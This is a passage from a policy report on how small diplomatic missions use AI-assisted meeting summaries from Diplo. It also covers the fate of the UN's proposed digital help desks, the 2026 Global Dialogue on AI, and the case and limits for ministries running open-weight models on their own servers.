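Diplo produces written reports for people who could not attend a meeting, and it has used AI to do so since May 2023. Software transcribes the speeches, and language models that Diplo has adapted for diplomatic subjects summarise each speaker's remarks and the whole session. Diplo says people check the quality. It publishes most reports within hours, often with a diagram of how the topics connect and sometimes with a chatbot that answers questions about the debate.

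Diplo reported on 289 sessions at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum, which lasted five days. If each session had lasted an hour, three diplomats working eight hours a day would have needed 12 days to watch them all. No mission would want to follow every session, so the actual time saved is smaller, but the summaries can help a mission of two or three people find the few sessions that affect it.

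Diplo summarised every speech in the UN General Assembly's general debate that September and listed which states had supported each of the main points on AI and digital policy. A delegate looking for allies on a proposal could start with that list.

Foloppe interviewed diplomats from six small missions in Geneva and three outside experts, one of them from Diplo. They agreed that AI could produce reports of meetings a diplomat had missed, though Foloppe did not measure how much time this would save. Small missions often share notes when one of them is absent. An AI-assisted report gives them another source, which matters if the colleague who took the notes was interested in different issues.

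These reports rely on what speakers say in recorded or public sessions, so they miss the informal bargaining. They also depend on UN recordings, and diplomats told Foloppe that the UN's shortage of money had greatly reduced its webcasts and meeting records. Having fewer records makes summaries more valuable to a mission that missed the meeting, but harder for Diplo to produce.

Accuracy is a further concern. Digital Watch promises "accurate transcripts" in *Just-in-time reporting with a human-AI edge*, but attaches a warning about accuracy to its report on the Caribbean speakers' session. The report labels everyone who spoke from the floor "Audience", so readers often can't tell who made a point. It also gets the Compact's name wrong, so either nobody at Diplo checked the text or whoever did missed the error.

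Diplomats who follow digital policy would notice that mistake, but they might not notice if a summary left out a reservation or attributed an objection to the wrong state. AI models have improved greatly since 2023, so such errors are probably rarer now, but Diplo doesn't appear to publish an error rate. One diplomat told Foloppe that people should use AI only on subjects they know well enough to check. Yet the missions with the least expertise have the most to gain from a summary. A reasonable compromise is to use the report to find the relevant passage, then listen to the recording before telling the capital what a state said. The check takes minutes, so diplomats still keep most of the time the report saves them.

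Diplo wants to automate more of a mission's work. Foloppe describes Diplo's "Geneva AI Attaché", still in development in 2025, which would gather background information, prepare reports and draft official statements. However, seven of the nine interviewees did not expect AI to reduce the imbalance of power in negotiations.

### Dependence on donors and on one intermediary

The governments that pay for this support also take part in negotiations on digital policy. The Swiss foreign ministry, the Swiss communications office and the canton of Geneva support the Geneva Internet Platform. The United States supported Policy Meets Tech, Britain supported the March 2024 dialogue, and Germany and Britain funded the New York training in 2023. The German state owns GIZ, which supported the African programme.

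This makes some of the help unreliable. Policy Meets Tech stopped when its project ended, even though participants wanted more. The Circle continued with the platform's longer-term Swiss support. A small mission can't organise its work around a service that may end in the middle of a negotiation.

Donors could also influence which subjects Diplo covers and how it presents them. There is no evidence that any donor changed a briefing, but Switzerland has an obvious interest in where negotiations take place. DiploFoundation says the platform contributes directly to Swiss foreign policy goals and strengthens Geneva's position as a hub for digital policy. Kurbalija's warning that small states would lose out if negotiations moved to New York also supports Geneva's position. He may be right, but delegations should also hear from people with no stake in the location.

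Relying on one organisation's summaries creates a different problem, because anyone who summarises a debate has to decide what to leave out. A large mission can check the summary against its own notes, but a small mission that missed the meeting can't. If many small missions use the same report, they may all overlook the same point. In 2023 Diplo also gave two briefings to the co-facilitators, the ambassadors leading the negotiations on the Compact. The contact probably helps its staff understand the talks, but the same organisation was then explaining the issues to the people running the process and to many of those taking part.

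Missions have other sources. The UN published a machine-made transcript of the July 2026 Dialogue's session on AI divides, marked as not an official record. CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026), from a non-profit that works on trade and development, summarised the opening day. CUTS has a link to Diplo, though, since the director of its Geneva office was on Diplo's list of lecturers in 2024. United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm, also has a project to connect scientists with diplomats in Geneva. UNU's *Trusted Spaces for Science, Technology and Diplomacy* (2025) says that diplomats often have "no structured access to expertise". This is discouraging, since the Geneva Internet Platform had begun its briefings eleven years earlier, but UNU was making the case for its own project.

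Diplo describes the platform as neutral, but doesn't seem to have replied directly to concerns about its donors or its role as an intermediary. It came closest in its answers to Foloppe, where it called AI an "efficiency multiplier" that was not neutral and might reinforce inequalities of power, and named inaccuracy, bias and a lack of transparency among the risks. It also recommended that missions adapt open-source models themselves. According to Digital Watch's profile, Diplo aims to build assistants that show the basis for their answers. Delegates could then check a claim against the original speech but couldn't see what Diplo had chosen not to cover, so this would only partly remedy their reliance on its summaries.

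## Inclusion proposals, from digital help desks to locally run AI

Diplo's courses and briefings depend on one organisation and its donors. In 2019 a UN panel recommended something more permanent, a public service that would advise governments on digital policy on request. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had convened this High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018, with Melinda Gates and Alibaba founder Jack Ma as co-chairs. Kurbalija and Amandeep Singh Gill jointly led its secretariat, according to the UN's *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. The secretariat supported the Panel's work, but the Panel made the recommendations, so they are not Kurbalija's alone.

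### Digital help desks

The second recommendation of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation was to establish regional and global "digital help desks". The Panel's *Recommendations* start from the problem that many people who decide on technology policy don't understand the technology well enough. They have to choose which infrastructure to fund, what skills to teach and how to regulate companies without discouraging innovation. Governments, local businesses and civil society groups could take such questions to the desk for their region. Staff with regional expertise would advise them, run training, do research and recommend software. The Panel suggested that bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN could lead the regional desks, while a global desk coordinated them.

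If a company had offered a Caribbean government an AI system for detecting tax fraud, an official could have asked the help desk what to test before buying it and whether an open-source alternative existed. Diplo's courses may teach officials to ask vendors better questions, but a help desk could also have helped them judge the answers. It would have been as useful to the procurement offices that UNDP was concerned about as to foreign ministries.

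The recommendation covers all countries, and the emphasis on small states came from people who were explaining or promoting it. Diplo's 2019 article *Digital governance* says the desk would help "in particular those from small and developing countries". EuroDIG's *Digital Cooperation* (2019), a consultation page from a European forum on internet policy, describes the desk's purpose in much the same way.

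Kurbalija's *Answering digital policy calls* (2019) lists the weak inclusion of small and developing countries among the gaps the Panel had found. The Panel offered three models for digital governance, and Kurbalija thought the most mature was an expanded Internet Governance Forum. It would include a help desk and a "Cooperation Accelerator" to connect meetings on the same subject. The organisers of AI events, for example, could each specialise in ethics, security or standards. This would have eased the problem of too many forums, which capacity building does not solve. The forum also already had a UN mandate, which was an advantage because Kurbalija saw no willingness to create new ones.

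Kurbalija presented the Panel's report at EuroDIG's annual meeting on 19 June 2019, nine days after the Panel submitted it. Digital Watch's *Digital cooperation* (2019) reports that he considered the help desk the "lowest hanging fruit" for the follow-up. Asked what the recommendations would cost, he said the Panel had discussed funding but had not recommended a specific way to provide it, and that there was a willingness to support the proposals.

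### What became of the help desks

The UN organised eight discussion groups on the Panel's recommendations, including one on help desks. Guterres drew on their advice in the UN's *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), where he described help desks as only "one potential solution". He agreed that countries needed much more help, but argued that much of the existing training was "supply-driven", based on what providers offered rather than what countries needed. He also wanted better evidence on which methods worked. Diplo's fixed list of courses could also be called supply-driven, although its African programme added briefings at diplomats' request.

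Guterres chose to coordinate the organisations that already offered training. ITU and UNDP would map what was available and lead a joint facility for digital capacity. A wider network could act as a clearing house, directing governments' requests to organisations that might provide advice or money. This is less than the Panel had proposed, because a help desk would deal with the requests itself.

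ITU and UNDP launched the facility in May 2021. ITU says it was for those whom existing training did not serve. UNDP (2022) reported two early results. The agencies analysed the main gaps and opportunities in Moldova's digital development as a basis for a new national strategy. They also helped produce an online course on digital transformation for civil servants in small island developing states. Both projects dealt with governments' domestic work, and neither was specifically about AI or diplomacy.

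In December 2024, the UN's *Digital Capacity* website for people seeking training still listed the facility and offered a searchable database of providers. It is unclear how much the facility has done since 2022.

The UN and the regional organisations don't appear to have opened any desk under that name. Governments got a directory, some training and a way to request technical assistance, but two global agencies, ITU and UNDP, took the lead instead of regional bodies. This is probably partly because the Panel made nobody responsible for running or funding the desks. ITU and UNDP already had staff and expertise, so extending their work was easier than setting up new services.

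Diplo already provided something similar to one part of a help desk. Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* compares its own database of more than a thousand digital policy bodies and processes to that part. The database can help a small mission find the right forum, but it can't advise on a contract. Because of this overlap, Kurbalija's organisation would also have been well placed to seek funding if donors had backed the idea.

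### Proposals to later UN processes

Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) presents three drafts of the compact that Diplo produced as an experiment. Diplo's AI system generated two in March 2024, using notes from the dialogue for Geneva diplomats, participants' conversations with a chatbot and background documents. Students wrote the third, with some help from AI, at a summer school in August 2023.

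The longer of the two AI-generated drafts includes commitments to develop language models in local languages, pool resources for them within a region, and support "bottom-up AI" that deals with local problems. The shorter one says that the follow-up to the Compact should address the limits on developing countries' capacity to take part in digital cooperation. These ideas are close to Kurbalija's, but they come partly from the diplomats at the dialogue, and it is unclear whether Diplo sent the drafts to the UN. Similar wording in the final Compact would not show that Diplo influenced it, because many governments and organisations were contributing ideas.

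It is also unclear what Kurbalija or Diplo formally proposed to the AI Advisory Body, the 2025 WSIS review or the Global Dialogue. Diplo briefed missions on all three, but this does not show that it made proposals. None of the results can be credited to Kurbalija or Diplo without evidence that they asked for them.

The UN did adopt several measures related to his concerns. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel on AI. The WSIS review ended that December, when states adopted a 20-page document by consensus. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, the document covers capacity development and how to fund it, and welcomes the two new AI bodies. A state can support all these broad aims without committing money.

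The UN's response looks weakest in its funding. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports that donors had committed $8.6 million by March 2026. The first commitments dated from November 2023, so this is less than $4 million a year, close to the annual income of Diplo alone. The money had to cover AI governance, public digital infrastructure, open-source software and other work. That is very little for a fund meant to support cooperation among all UN members, though it is only part of what the UN spends on capacity, since UN agencies have their own training budgets.

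The fund was also raising money to bring a "limited number" of people from developing countries to the Global Dialogue. The resolution that created the Dialogue encourages donors to pay for such travel but doesn't require them to. Travel money helps governments that would otherwise send nobody, but it doesn't pay for preparation.

Gill, who had led the Panel's secretariat with Kurbalija, was by then the UN's special envoy for digital technologies and chaired the fund's steering committee. Any lasting effect of the Panel's ideas on the UN is at least as likely to have come through him as through Kurbalija.

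### Attendance and influence at the Global Dialogue

Over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The UN has 193 members, which means few countries had no attendees. El Salvador and Estonia, both fairly small, provided the co-chairs.

These figures don't show who influenced the discussion. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, written for Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, Aneja and Gupta (2026) credit the organisers with consulting widely. More than half of the written suggestions before the meeting came from Asia and Africa, and participants could comment on how the Dialogue should work. But it was unclear how the organisers would use these suggestions. Aneja and Gupta also argue that putting officials, company executives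 and civil society groups in one room does not remove differences in power between them.

This supports Kurbalija's view that a seat is not enough, but the other criticisms are harder for him to answer. The Dialogue has no authority to turn what people say into enforceable commitments. The United States, where many leading AI companies are based, stayed out of it or took only a marginal part. Training might have helped delegates make stronger statements in Geneva, but it would not have given the meeting power over those companies.

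The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue that commitments on AI needed financing and measurable progress. This is a more practical test than attendance, because a government could check after a year whether it had received money or training, while the effect of a speech would be much harder to judge.

Chatham House is more hopeful about what states can do without the two AI superpowers. It discusses a proposal from the Geneva meeting for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and let smaller coalitions work on shared problems. Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on basics such as common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents. Chatham House accepts that this could not bind the United States or China. But a small state could reuse other countries' work instead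 of writing everything itself, so it would need less expertise.

Aneja and Gupta also want regional forums that meet regularly and have their own resources, along with practical tools such as procurement standards. These forums would be for deliberation, while the Panel's help desks were for advice. But both proposals would give regions a permanent role and help governments with domestic decisions, so the gap the Panel identified was still there seven years later.

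### The case for running AI locally

Aneja and Gupta dispute the assumption that more access to AI is always good for developing countries. Kurbalija partly agrees. In his January 2026 webinar, he suggested that these countries might benefit from adopting AI more slowly and focusing on preserving their own knowledge. When they use AI, he wants them to run it themselves where possible. He has made this case in interviews and talks, not as a UN proposal.

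According to Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), the machine-written record of the webinar, Kurbalija called this "technically feasible, financially affordable, and ethically desirable". He expected small language models to run on an institution's own servers, as Diplo's already did, and perhaps on mobile phones. His main concern was whether such a model stayed under its user's control or sent what it learned to a central system. He thought the data protection debate missed part of the problem, because people who use AI to summarise a meeting also hand over their ideas and judgement.

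If a diplomat pastes a negotiating brief into an online chatbot, the text goes to the supplier's computers. The supplier may promise not to keep it, but the foreign ministry can't easily check. The supplier can also raise the price, replace the model with one that behaves differently, or withdraw the service, perhaps because its government has told it to.

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, removes much of this dependence. The ministry can run the model on its own machine, so the brief never has to leave the building. The model stays the same until the ministry changes it, and keeps working even if the developer goes out of business. Staff can also adapt it to the ministry's past statements or to a local language. The ministry gets all these benefits only if it runs the model itself. If it rents an open-weight model from a cloud company, it can change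 supplier more easily but still sends its text elsewhere.

Running AI locally doesn't make an institution fully independent. Kurbalija said Diplo had close to 500 connections between its systems and other AI tools, and warned that such connections could let attackers in. If an organisation this committed to local AI still has so many, a ministry with fewer engineers will probably have them too.

### Limits of local models

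The first obstacle is computing power. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its parameters in memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. One with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes and a server with several specialised chips, and more if a whole ministry uses it at once. Kurbalija's claim that local AI is affordable is right for small models but not for the largest ones, especially in countries with few data centres and unreliable electricity.

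The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed models in capability, and those small enough to run on a laptop are further behind. Kurbalija played this down in the webinar, arguing that language models had reached a plateau and that adding chips would no longer produce better answers. That prediction was wrong, as models continued to improve quickly during 2026. Aneja and Gupta report that by July the UN's scientific panel was concerned that AI's capabilities were growing faster than the methods for managing its risks.

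His case for local models only requires a small model to be good enough for the task, even if AI capabilities don't plateau, and small models have improved too. A diplomat looking for the paragraphs on technology transfer in a long draft may not need the most capable system. The lag matters more when the other side has a better model. A ministry using a weaker model to look for flaws in its own software could miss one that an attacker's model finds. A large delegation with the latest systems might also prepare more thoroughly for a negotiation.

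Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and Kurbalija credited DeepSeek and other Chinese developers with much of the recent progress. Chatham House describes the choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones as difficult, with questions of safety and governance. A Chinese model on a ministry's own server doesn't have to send anything to China, and its developer can't switch it off, so in these respects the ministry is less dependent than it would be with an American online service.

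But the developer has chosen the training data and decided how the model should handle sensitive subjects. Diplomats who ask about Taiwan or the South China Sea may therefore get an answer that favours Beijing's position. They can reduce this risk by comparing answers from models made in several countries. A ministry also relies on Chinese companies to keep releasing new models. If they stopped, it could keep using the old one but would fall further behind. It can partly protect itself by storing its documents and instructions in a form that works with other models.

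Someone also has to choose, install and test the model and keep the server secure. A mission of five diplomats is unlikely to have anyone who can do this, and the Apprenticeship is too short to train a diplomat as a systems engineer. A regional help desk could have done this work for many governments at once, since the Panel wanted the desks to recommend open-source products.

Chatham House suggests that countries pool computing resources and expertise, and mentions an African initiative that develops models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies. Small states could similarly share a server and a few engineers, which would be more realistic than a server for every mission. They would need to keep their files separate, because they may disagree in negotiations.
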